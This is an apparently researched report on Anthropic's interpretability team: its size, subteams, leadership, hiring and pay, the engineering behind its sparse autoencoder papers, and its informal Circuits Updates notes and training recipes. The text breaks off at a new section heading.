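The estimate of 50 was the team's own and appeared in a recruitment note, but people in such a small field probably know most of the others. If the team had missed half the field and the true number were 100, its share would fall to 17%. That would still be large for a single group, but a bigger one could exist elsewhere.

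The estimate also covered only full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. It presumably left out professors and students who worked on the subject part-time, and it didn't include researchers who study other ways of explaining a model's behaviour. "One of the largest groups of its kind" therefore means one of the largest groups trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, not one of the largest in interpretability as a whole.

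The most useful comparison for a later date is with Google DeepMind. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a change of direction at Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The article has eight authors, compared with the 18 people on Anthropic's team in mid-2024. But some members of the DeepMind team may not have worked on it, so the team may have been larger. Google DeepMind had also advertised for scientists and engineers to join a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, which would use models' internal activity to make them safer in products. The company's interpretability researchers may therefore have been spread over more than one group.

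Anthropic's interpretability team was almost certainly one of the largest in 2024, and it probably still is, since it kept recruiting. Neither source includes the two companies' current headcounts, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's team is the largest.

### Subteams

The April 2024 notes list three main groups: dictionary learning, attention and circuits. The dictionary learning group worked on sparse autoencoders, and the names of the other two refer to attention heads and to the way features combine into computations. Anthropic's job advertisement from the same month, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, also refers to three subteams. The whole team had 17 people, so the subteams averaged fewer than six members each.

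In the same collection, Olah and Adam Jermyn announced a fourth, smaller group, the experimental working group on network designs that Interpretability shared with Pretraining.

The group was formed because some standard parts of a transformer make interpretability research harder. One is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to keep them in a steady range. Because the scale depends on all the activations together, it is hard to tell how much any one component contributed to the result. The team had spent years trying to get rid of this step. It had also tried a different kind of neuron, called SoLU, meant to be easier to interpret, but eventually decided that this was the wrong approach. Olah and Jermyn thought that changing the design of models early might save a lot of effort later. They needed Pretraining's help because a design is useful to Anthropic only if the company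 can train a large model with it.

The project seems to have lasted, since a version of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job listing that was online in January 2026 still mentions it. The listing also mentions frequent joint work with Alignment Science and Societal Impacts. In mid-2024 the company described the borders between its teams as "porous", which makes the size of any one team harder to determine.

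By April 2026 there was also a "model psych team" led by Jack Lindsey, who confirmed in the podcast that it was part of Interpretability. The team studied what he called higher-order forms of cognition in models, such as personality traits, emotional reactions, introspection and the ability to tell a real situation from a test. He said that if the rest of interpretability resembles neuroscience, this work lies on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology.

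It isn't clear whether the psych team replaced one of the three earlier groups or joined them. Some of the older work continued, since Conerly and others published HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads, in 2026.

### Offices, pay and backgrounds

In mid-2024 the team had members in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London. San Francisco had the most, and they came into the office several days a week. Anthropic also accepted remote workers if they spent about a quarter of the year at one of its offices. The advertisements from January 2026 were stricter:

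| Post | Online in | Location | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | April 2024 | San Francisco, London, New York, Seattle or remote | $280,000 to $600,000 |
| Research scientist | January 2026 | San Francisco; remote only for exceptional candidates | $315,000 to $560,000 |
| Team manager | April 2024 | San Francisco strongly preferred; other offices possible | $320,000 to $485,000 |
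| Research manager | January 2026 | San Francisco, three days a week | $340,000 to $425,000 |

The salaries exclude company shares, which Anthropic described in 2024 as a major part of a manager's pay. The new location rules suggest that the company wanted new colleagues to work in the same building. The rules applied to applicants, so existing members in London or Boston may not have had to move.

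Members had come from neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering. Lindsey has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, for which he modelled brain activity that others had recorded. He told the podcast that he switched fields largely because "real neuroscience is just way too hard". Researchers can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and must persuade the animal to do the task. With a language model, they can record every neuron and repeat the task as often as they like.

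Anthropic wanted research scientists with a strong record in any science and some work on interpretability. It warned applicants that the field's first textbook was years away. Applicants also had to enjoy writing up their results, including experiments that found nothing, which makes sense for a team that publishes many informal notes.

Applicants in 2026 needed a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. Olah himself has no degree. In both 2024 and 2026, Anthropic's advertisement for scientists told applicants that everyone on the team wrote code, ran experiments and interpreted the results. The 2024 version also included a company-wide statement that there were no boundaries between engineering and research. Anthropic had dropped that statement by January 2026, though the interpretability team apparently still worked that way.

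### Who leads the team

Olah has the clearest formal title. Anthropic calls him "our research lead" in both January 2026 advertisements. The text may be older, since it describes papers from 2025 as the team's most recent work. The title covers only part of what the head of a research group usually does.

When Anthropic was looking for managers in 2024, it explained that each subteam needed leadership in research, engineering, projects and people, which it thought was too much for one person once a team had grown. It therefore paired a technical lead with a manager. The lead had the main responsibility for research direction, and the manager usually handled projects, careers, performance and recruitment, though some pairs divided the work differently. Managers were also expected to improve routines such as reading groups and reviews of research and code.

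The managers' job had become more technical by 2026. In 2024, a year of technical experience was an advantage but not a requirement. On the later page, Anthropic asks for a background in machine learning or a related field and a deep understanding of the team's technical work. It also describes the research lead as an "individual contributor", someone who does research without managing staff. This would fit Olah, but could equally refer to one of the technical leads the subteams had in 2024. Neither page names a manager.

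In mid-2024, Anthropic wrote that the team planned its research around the Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to reach certain safety milestones before developing or releasing more capable models. Within those limits, the daily work was "very exploratory".

Bylines give some idea of who else had influence. In January 2024, Olah, Shan Carter, Jermyn, Joshua Batson and Henighan signed a note setting out the team's priorities, and in April the same five signed its hiring plans. They were probably the team's senior members, since they twice spoke for the whole team about its future, but neither note gives their titles. Some may have been managers and others technical leads.

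Batson and Jermyn are also listed as editors of the note that Chen and Lindsey wrote for the April 2025 *Circuits Updates*. This was a real responsibility, because no outside editor checks what appears on the Thread, but they may have done it only for that note. The January 2026 page for managers recommends a Stanford lecture by Batson as an introduction to the team's work, and a podcast with Emmanuel Ameisen. Batson and Ameisen evidently represented the team in public, but this doesn't show that either of them managed anyone.

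Both kinds of evidence bear on Lindsey's position. He told the podcast that he led the psych team but didn't really know his official job title. Eight months later, on December 3, 2026, he alone signed the announcement of the whole team's new priorities, whereas five people had signed its predecessor in 2024. He may have taken over the team's leadership or written on behalf of a group that still included Olah.

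Olah is also one of Anthropic's co-founders, which gives him a standing in the company that doesn't depend on the team. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, a separate company belonging to the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The first members of that company will be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the five other co-founders, including Olah.

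## Engineering behind the sparse autoencoder papers (2023 and 2024)

In October 2023 the interpretability team published results from a sparse autoencoder trained on a one-layer model. Less than eight months later it had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time, and its largest autoencoder had grown from 131,072 features to about 34 million. Much of the work in between was storing, moving and sorting data, so the team needed more engineers.

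### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of attention heads and one layer of 512 neurons, unlike the models in the team's 2021 paper, which had no neurons. As the team had feared, the neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on the neurons' activations. They concentrated on one with 4,096 features, some of which each responded to a single recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

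The team had first tried to train models without superposition, but Brian Chen produced models whose neurons still responded to a mixture of things even though they typically fired one at a time. The team also tried standard dictionary learning methods, which overfitted their training data. Bricken and colleagues settled on the sparse autoencoder partly because it is a weak method, and a stronger one might find features that the model can't use. It also works well on very large datasets, and they had noticed that features became sharper with more data. They trained it on 8 billion examples, each a list of 512 activations.

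Bricken and colleagues also estimated what a larger model would require. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 times as many features would need 10,000 weights to detect each of its million features and another 10,000 to turn each one back into activations, or 20 billion in total. By the same calculation, the autoencoder with 4,096 features had about 4 million weights. They warned that training an autoencoder as large as the first might cost more than training the model under study. They expected much of the field's progress to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", but took some comfort in the leading AI companies' experience with such problems.

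Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper appeared on the Thread on May 21, 2024, and on arXiv only two years later. Many of the features in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features | Share that were dead | Features left (calculated) |
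|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

In a mid-2024 engineering post, Anthropic wrote that the team had found "tens of millions" of features in Sonnet. That count is right only if it includes dead features. Excluding those, there were about 15 million, and many of them probably overlap because all three autoencoders were trained on the same layer. Some dead features may activate very rarely, but nobody can interpret a feature without seeing it activate.

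Anthropic kept Sonnet's size secret, so outsiders can't work out how big the autoencoders were. If the model represented each token with only 1,000 numbers, the largest autoencoder would have had about 67 billion weights. Adly Templeton wrote the code that split an autoencoder across several chips.

In a job advertisement apparently posted between the two papers, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic told applicants that superposition had turned from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge". This was too optimistic. Templeton and colleagues had searched only one layer, halfway through the model, and thought they might have found less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the features. They wrote that finding all of them with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet, so the field needed far more efficient algorithms.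 They also had no reliable way to tell whether one set of features was better than another. More engineers could help the team run larger experiments, but solving these two problems required new ideas.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

An autoencoder learns from the activations that a model produces while processing text. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so their activations have a lot in common. The team shuffles the activations before training because the autoencoder might otherwise learn patterns that come only from their order.

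At first, all the data fit on a single GPU, the chip used for most machine learning, and shuffling was trivial. When the data no longer fit, the team split the shuffling among many jobs, which are programs that can run on separate machines. It chose a random order for the whole dataset and assigned each job one section of the shuffled dataset. Each job read through all the data and wrote out the records that belonged in its section.

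This was quick to program but scaled badly. Shuffling took hours, and later days. Adding machines helped little, because every job still had to read all the data. At 1 GB per second, for example, a job would take about 28 hours to read 100 TB.

According to Anthropic, the data had reached 100 TB (100 billion records of 1 KB each) by the time the team was working on *Towards Monosemanticity*. That record size fits the one-layer model, whose 512 activations take up 1 KB at two bytes each. But the paper's appendix gives 10 billion records, which would be only 10 TB. The larger figure may refer to data the team collected but didn't use in the paper, or one of the two may be a mistake.

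The team found a better method in a blog post and extended it to several rounds, or passes. In Anthropic's example, each job can hold 100 GB in memory and writes 100 files. With 100 TB of data, it would work like this:

1. A thousand jobs each read a different 100 GB, shuffle it in memory and write it out as 100 numbered files of 1 GB.
2. All the files with the same number go into one pile. This gives 100 piles of 1 TB, and each pile will fill one hundredth of the final order. The records in a pile still need shuffling, because those from the same job sit together.
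3. A pile of 1 TB doesn't fit in memory, so ten jobs share it and repeat the procedure. They split it into 100 smaller piles of 10 GB. Across the whole dataset, there are now 10,000 of these.
4. Each small pile fits in memory. A job reads it, shuffles it and writes it out in its final order.

Every record goes through three passes. In general, *p* passes can handle 100 GB × 100^(*p*−1), which is 100 GB for one pass, 10 TB for two and 1,000 TB for three. A 100 TB dataset therefore needs three passes.

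Anthropic didn't report how many jobs the old method used, so any comparison of the two has to be a calculation. The one below assumes that each job in the old method also had 100 GB of memory and had to hold its whole section there:

| Data | Jobs, old method | Total read, old method | Passes, new method | Total read, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 1 | 0.1 TB | 1 | 0.1 TB |
| 10 TB | 100 | 1,000 TB | 2 | 20 TB |
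| 100 TB | 1,000 | 100,000 TB | 3 | 300 TB |
| 1,000 TB | 10,000 | 10,000,000 TB | 3 | 3,000 TB |

For 100 TB of data, the old method reads about 333 times as much as the new one. Even with only ten jobs, and far more room for each, it would have read 1,000 TB, over three times as much as the new method. The new method writes 300 TB instead of 100 TB, but the increase is small compared with the reduction in reading. The gap in reading widens as the data grow. With ten times as much data, the old method needs ten times as many jobs, each reading ten times as much, so its total reading rises a hundredfold. The new method's total rises about tenfold, plus an occasional extra pass.

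Anthropic acknowledged that its shuffling method was not novel and that faster ones exist. The team only needed to remove the bottleneck, and afterwards it "stopped thinking about shuffling". Jonathan Marcus wrote the scalable shuffle for the 2024 paper, with help from Tom Conerly.

### The examples shown for each feature

Researchers label a feature by looking at text that activates it. Readers of the two papers can do the same on interactive pages, which show such passages with each token shaded by how strongly the feature activates on it. One of Sonnet's features activates most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

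Showing only the examples that activate a feature most strongly would make the feature look more specific than it is. For example, the Golden Gate feature also responds weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The team therefore also collects random examples, which readers of the 2024 paper can see by clicking on a feature's number.

By mid-2024 the team was drawing these examples from 100 million tokens of text, for millions of features. The largest autoencoder had 3.4 quadrillion combinations of token and feature. Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, which leaves at most about 30 billion combinations that matter, still a lot to sort through. A single job used to do all the work, and Anthropic described the four-stage process that replaced it.

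In the first stage, each job processes one slice of the text and one group of features. For each feature, the job keeps a fixed number of the tokens that activate the feature most, plus ten times as many tokens chosen at random from all those that activate it. The jobs don't have to run Claude again because the team has already stored its activations.

Other jobs then combine the results for each feature. If the team wants the 20 strongest examples and has cut the text into 1,000 slices, the job selects the strongest 20 from 20,000 candidates, 20 from each slice. No top example is lost, because a token among the 20 strongest in the whole text must also be among the 20 strongest in its own slice.

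A token is hard to interpret without context, so the team also needs to know how strongly the feature responds to the words around it. At first, each job looked up the stored activations for its own features' examples, but these were scattered across the dataset and hard to read selectively. The team added a third stage to sort them, in which each job goes through one slice of the stored activations and copies what each group of features will need into a separate file.

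In the last stage, a job opens the file for its group, calculates the activations on the surrounding words and saves everything in a format the website can display. The new shuffle works in much the same way, with one job sorting data into files so that a later job doesn't have to search the whole dataset.

The team used the pages for its own research before publishing them. For the 2023 paper, it made pages for every feature in 90 autoencoders and held a "Feature Party", where colleagues from elsewhere in Anthropic helped explore the features. The 2024 examples came from two public collections of text, not from Anthropic's own training data. They include none of the conversations Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude, so they may poorly represent features that mainly concern Claude's exchanges with users.

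### Infrastructure only after success

Many of the team's ideas fail, so it doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until the idea has shown some success. For example, the team could have written a shuffle that scaled from the start, but the extra effort would have been wasted if sparse autoencoders had failed, as the models without superposition did. The team can still do a modest amount of work on tools for an unproven idea, as Robert Lasenby did for those models.

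The team can put up with a bad solution for too long. Shuffling, for example, had become "a major headache" by the time of the 2023 paper. Strad, a blogger who summarised the team's video discussion of its engineering work, reported that team members saw recognising which code they would use once and which would last as an important skill.

After the 2023 results, the team built more software and routines that were meant to last. Its experiments consisted of many jobs that depended on one another, such as collecting activations, shuffling them and training an autoencoder. Marcus built the main software that ran these jobs in the right order, based on a prototype by Tom Henighan, and worked with Chen on a web page for tracking their progress. Conerly persuaded the team to repeat a standard set of training runs regularly, so that researchers could compare new experiments with them and notice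 if a code change had accidentally made results worse. Templeton organised a cleanup of the hastily written early code with nine co-authors on the 2024 paper, including Jack Lindsey, the neuroscientist who later led the model psych team.

### Scientists and engineers

Anthropic advertised for research scientists and research engineers separately, but described the two jobs almost identically. In the advertisement for scientists that was online in April 2024, Anthropic listed four duties: developing methods to reverse-engineer models, running experiments, building infrastructure and communicating results. It listed the same duties in the same words for engineers, but swapped methods and infrastructure so that infrastructure came first.

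Engineers didn't need the research record that the company asked of scientists, but they did need significant software experience and a wish to learn about the research. Salaries for both roles started at $280,000, with a maximum of $520,000 for engineers and $600,000 for scientists.

In a mid-2024 post, Anthropic called research and engineering "inseparable". It wrote that team members often improved the current system until it could handle a larger experiment, ran the experiment and then went back to research. The post was meant to attract engineers, who might worry about ending up as support staff, so the contribution statements in the two papers are a useful check on that claim.

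Neither statement gives job titles, but both show people doing engineering and research. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and Templeton wrote much of the basic software and researched how to train the autoencoders. Their co-authors added that it was hard to convey how much work this took. Chen built the interface for exploring features and ran the experiments that led the team to move away from models without superposition.

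The 2024 statement is much longer and shows more specialisation. It credits 14 of the 26 authors with infrastructure, tools or core algorithms. At least seven of those also analysed features or ran experiments for the results sections, though the only engineering two of them had done was to help with the code cleanup. Lindsey, for example, built an interface for changing the strength of a feature, then led the experiments that used it. But Marcus worked almost entirely on infrastructure and training, while Joshua Batson and Chris Olah worked almost entirely on analysis, guidance and writing. Henighan led the project for both papers, and Shan Carter, who had founded Distill with Olah, managed the whole team.

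The order of the authors also shows how much the team valued engineering. "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) lists Templeton and Conerly first and marks only them as core contributors. They mostly worked on making the training work at a larger scale. "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) had listed Conerly sixth, without a mark, and credited Conerly with general help on infrastructure and code quality and with speeding up the visualisations.

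Emmanuel Ameisen is an example of someone who moved to the interpretability team from fine-tuning. The 2023 paper lists Ameisen among the colleagues thanked for helping to explore features. Ameisen was an author on the 2024 paper. For that paper, Ameisen helped to scale the analysis tools to millions of features, and designed and analysed an example of Sonnet reasoning in several steps.

In the 2025 interview, a host of Latent Space suggested that research seemed more valuable than engineering and asked how an engineer could "jump the wall". Ameisen disagreed with the premise because carrying out an idea is often harder than having it, certainly in fine-tuning and "to a certain extent" in interpretability. Few researchers can hand an idea to someone else and come back three months later for the result, and people who are good at testing ideas themselves can move to a completely different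 field. Someone who has made the move may underestimate how hard it is for others.

In 2023 and 2024, job titles on the team probably reflected people's backgrounds more than what they were allowed to do. Engineers could expect to start with infrastructure and scientists with methods, but the team credited anyone who did either kind of work. The author lists don't include job titles, so it is impossible to say how often engineers led research.

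The jobs seem to have grown apart since then, judging by three versions of the engineers' advertisement:

| Online in | Research duties | Research experience required | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 or early 2024 | Running experiments and developing methods | None | $280,000 to $520,000 |
| 2025 or early 2026 | Running and analysing experiments | Some | $315,000 to $560,000 |
| March 2026 | None | None | $315,000 to $560,000 |

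The middle version of Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Interpretability* offered engineers the same pay as scientists and asked for at least five years of experience building software. The version dated March 7, 2026 rewrote the job as building and running the systems that researchers use. Anthropic wrote that engineering had become a bottleneck and that the team's methods were now used in safety audits of new models, "with real deadlines". A researcher can test an idea with rough code, but an audit that has to finish before a model's release needs reliable software.

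Scientists' duties changed less, and the job advert online in January 2026 still included building infrastructure. By then Anthropic had also begun to advertise a third kind of post, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, with a salary of $320,000 to $485,000. The engineer would be an early member of a new infrastructure group within the team. The work includes managing petabytes of research data and setting up a secure environment in which researchers can experiment directly on the weights of the company's most advanced models.

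## The monthly Circuits Updates

*Circuits Updates* is a series of informal research notes that the interpretability team has published on the Thread since May 24, 2023. In the first issue, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team explained that some notes were early work it expected to publish more about, and others were minor points that would probably never become a paper. It asked readers to treat the results as if a colleague had shared them in a few minutes at a lab meeting. Later issues open with almost the same words.

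Other groups publish similar updates. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* is a set of "snippets" about sparse autoencoders that the researchers thought fell short of their standard for a full paper.

### How often the issues appear

Anthropic's feed for the Thread gives a date for each issue up to mid-2026, and one more followed in October:

| Year | Issues | Number |
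|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May, July | 2 |
| 2024 | January to April, June to September | 8 |
| 2025 | January, April, July to November | 7 |
| 2026 | May, June, October | at least 3 |

In September 2025 the team called the series "monthly", which was accurate for that summer and autumn and for most of 2024. Overall, an issue has come out about every two months. The two longest gaps lasted about six months each, from July 2023 to January 2024 and from November 2025 to June 1, 2026, when the May issue appeared. The team published *Towards Monosemanticity* during the first gap and HeadVis during the second.

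The issues have also become shorter. The April 2024 issue contains nine notes, but the September and November 2025 issues and the three from 2026 contain one each. Some informal notes now get their own page on the Thread. Since April 2025, most notes in the series have listed a colleague as editor.

### The training recipe of April 2024

One of the nine notes from April 2024 describes how the team trained sparse autoencoders. Tom Conerly and four colleagues published it 25 days before *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

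An autoencoder takes in a list of *n* activations, *x*, and works out a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature *i*. Each feature also has a decoder vector *d*ᵢ, a list of *n* numbers that gives the feature's direction. The autoencoder multiplies each decoder vector by the feature's strength, adds up the results and a constant, and so arrives at its reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

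loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features, each weighted by the length of its decoder vector. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Conerly and colleagues believed the weighting was their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. A feature with strength 10 and a decoder vector of length 1 contributes as much to the reconstruction as one with strength 1 and length 10. If the penalty counted only strength, the autoencoder could cut the penalty from 10 to 1 by lengthening the vector, without becoming sparser. The team had previously prevented this by fixing every length at 1. In the new version the lengths can vary, but the penalty is 10 in both cases.

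The formula trains the autoencoder to underestimate the strength of features, a known flaw that researchers call shrinkage. Suppose that λ is 5 and that a single feature, with a decoder vector of length 1, should have strength 10. At strength 10, the reconstruction has no error, but the penalty is 50. At strength 7.5, the squared error is 6.25 and the penalty is 37.5, so the loss falls to its minimum of 43.75. The team listed shrinkage among the problems it still had to solve.

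The note also gives default settings. In January 2025, Conerly and five colleagues published a successor, which they hoped would be a useful starting point for groups outside Anthropic:

| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A feature becomes active | When its input is above zero | When its input is above a threshold it has learned |
| Penalty for a stronger feature | Keeps rising in proportion | Levels off |
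| Default λ | 5 | 20 |
| λ rises from zero to its full value | Over the first 5% of training | Over the whole of training |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size (examples per step) | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | No default |

In both recipes, the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training. The team also multiplies all the data by one constant, so that the average length of *x* is √*n*. This scaling is meant to give λ the same meaning for models of different sizes.

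In 2024, the team admitted that it hadn't "ablated every decision", meaning it hadn't removed each part in turn to see whether it mattered. It had chosen the starting length of the decoder vectors "in an unprincipled way", and had worked only on lowering the loss, which was not what it ultimately cared about.

### What outsiders did with it

The finished paper on Sonnet gives only a brief overview of the method and refers readers to the April note for details. With the note, another laboratory could start on its own autoencoders almost a month earlier and begin from λ = 5 instead of searching for a value. It could leave out two remedies for dead features that the team had stopped using. It could also compare its results with the team's. On a one-layer model, for instance, raising λ from 2 to 10 had cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20, while the normalised error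 rose from 3% to 13%. The team also listed the recipe's weak points, so others could see where they might improve it. Researchers would have less reason to include choices they couldn't justify in a paper written to persuade reviewers.

Outside researchers did use it. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) applied the team's data scaling and sparsity penalty to Gemma 1 2B, an open Google model, and found that they made training more stable. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) credits Anthropic's team for a penalty weighted by the decoder vector, but measures the vector by adding up the absolute values of its numbers. For the vector (3, 4), that gives 7, while the team's measure gives 5. The two penalties can therefore favour different features, though a reader who saw only the citation would assume they were the same.

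The 2025 recipe took longer to catch on. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers "basically shrugged and ignored it" because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. The author eventually tried it for a paper that needed a comparison. It trained easily and worked on toy models, whereas Google DeepMind's original version of the same type of autoencoder had needed about two billion tokens of training and had never worked for the author on toy models. The author and colleagues then added Anthropic's version to SAELens, a public code library. Reviewers would probably have asked for the missing benchmarks, and adding them might have delayed publication but brought the recipe users sooner.

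### Small results, reviews and advice

Many notes report a single small result. In May 2026, Purvi Goel and two colleagues described two features that both seemed to be about the colour green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature was connected mainly to later features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the influential feature from each of ten groups of similar ones, and scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1, with 0.5 for guessing. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions of the features, and improved to 0.355 when it was also given their connections. Ten groups would be thin evidence for a full paper, but they are enough to warn colleagues that features with similar descriptions can have different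 effects.

Other notes describe ideas that the team had no time to pursue. In April 2024, Olah and three colleagues proposed training autoencoders to find features that are sparse in their effects on the model's output as well as in their activity. They had tried this briefly on a one-layer model and found the features about as good as the usual ones. They didn't expect to return to it for a few months and suggested that someone else might investigate in the meantime.

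The 2024 issues also review other groups' papers, including results unfavourable to the team's own methods. Emmanuel Ameisen and four colleagues covered an experiment in which Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did, which suggested that autoencoders make systematic mistakes. By September 2025 Gurnee was writing notes for the series himself. In June 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Conerly repeated experiments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They confirmed that both companies' new autoencoders gave more accurate reconstructions than the team's own for the same number of active features.

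In April 2025, Sam Zimmerman wrote advice for people who wanted to enter the field. Engineers usually needed to study the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the uncertainty of basic science. Academics more often lacked experience with large shared codebases, so Zimmerman suggested that they fix bugs in established open-source projects. The note also served as recruitment, and it ends with the team's address for job applicants.

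Two of the 2026 issues contain only work from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In June, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson described autoencoders trained on the average of a model's activations over a whole conversation turn. If 128 features are active on each token, a turn of 1,000 tokens produces 128,000 feature activations for a researcher to look through, but only 128 after averaging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features better as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, it picked out the right turn from ten 74% of the time using averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones.

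The note summarises a full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which used an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and a public collection of conversations. Outsiders can repeat this work much more easily than the team's experiments on Claude.

The October note by Ayonrinde and Lindsey is even shorter, with two paragraphs describing an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model is representing. The experiments are in a post on LessWrong, the code is on GitHub, the finished lenses are on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models), and a demonstration is on Neuronpedia (a site for exploring features). The Fellows now use *Circuits Updates* more to announce their research than to publish it.

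### The case for qualitative evidence

If these notes don't have to meet the standards of a mature paper, readers need some other way to judge them. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, published separately on the Thread in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argued that error bars and statistical tests are often the wrong place to start, because new sciences tend to begin with observations that nobody can yet measure well. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept.

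Their main target was the summary statistic, a single number that stands in for a large amount of data. Very different datasets can have the same average, spread and correlation. One number can be enough in a mature field, where researchers know what their measures leave out and often have only a few hypotheses to choose between. In a new field, the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, for example, would not have thought of nuclear reactions.

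Olah and Jermyn complained that some papers in and around the field define a metric, claim that it tracks something interesting and then measure it carefully, although the claim is the weak point. They gave an example from their own team, which in February 2024 had reported on a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function. This penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger and so reduces shrinkage. The statistics looked promising, but the researchers found the features harder to interpret when they inspected them.

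Olah and Jermyn proposed looking instead for the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. They argued that Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope would be convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. They made the same claim for the weights between the curve detectors in InceptionV1, though they accepted that people could disagree about what the pattern meant. They also acknowledged that researchers can easily fool themselves this way. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produce striking pictures whose structure comes mostly from the image itself.

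That warning also applies to sparse autoencoders. A page of passages about bridges has structure, but so does the text they came from, so the examples alone can't establish that the model uses the feature. In the April 2024 issue, Lindsey tested this by switching features off or doubling their strength in a four-layer model. These changes harmed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. The essay is most persuasive as advice on finding things to study. Once researchers have a definite question, such as which of two autoencoders has clearer features, they still need a fair comparison.

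In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly scored 100 features for consistency and complexity without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. They found no discernible difference between the types. The blind scoring kept the close inspection that Olah and Jermyn wanted, while preventing the researchers' expectations about each type from biasing the scores.

### When preliminary results live on

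The same experiment changed the team's view of the tanh penalty. Like the autoencoders trained with tanh, the new ones had some features that were active unusually often, but these seemed interpretable after all. Cunningham and Conerly wrote that tanh might not be as bad as the team had thought, and the January 2025 recipe uses a tanh penalty in combination with other changes. Within a year, the team had reported the idea, used it as a cautionary example, partly reversed its view and recommended it, so the March essay no longer reflected the team's position by the following winter.

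A technique called ghost grads went the other way. It gives dead features an extra push during training to account for whatever the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed it in the January 2024 issue. The team found a bug in its version the next month, and by April it no longer used the technique, since fewer than 1% of its features were dead and ghost grads didn't lower the loss. It added notices to earlier notes saying that its views had changed. Yet *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (December 2025) still used ghost grads and cited the original note. The choice may have been sensible, because the paper's autoencoders also kept the decoder vectors at length 1, as the team's had before April 2024, and may have had more dead features. But an informal note looks much like a reviewed paper in a list of references, and the notices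 help only readers who go back to the page.

Informal notes can also contain mistakes that a reviewer might have caught. The January 2025 recipe originally gave a range for the decoder's starting weights that was too small by a factor of √*n*, where *n* is the number of activations in the model. With 10,000 activations, that is a factor of 100. The team posted a correction at the top of the page, but the note still recommends a λ of around 10 in one paragraph and 20 in another.

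Readers sometimes act as reviewers after publication. Three days after the team published a note on features active on a large share of tokens, it added a discussion of two related papers that Neel Nanda had pointed out. Nanda had worked on the team's first papers, so the addition depended on an expert who already followed its work closely.

Releasing the training recipes early was worth the risk, because anyone who tries a bad one will probably notice that the loss stays high or the features die. Claims about what a model represents are harder to check, especially for Claude, whose activations outsiders can't see. A researcher who wants to build on such a claim should first look for a later paper or an independent replication.

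## Two long interactive reports, on circuit tracing (2025) and a global workspace (2026)

On March 27, 2025, the team published two companion papers that traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, took to reach its answers. On July 6, 2026, it published an even longer paper about a small set of internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seem to represent the concepts the model is reasoning with. Both releases had interactive figures and a shorter version for general readers. The 2026 release also included working code and comments from outside experts.

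### The papers and their authors

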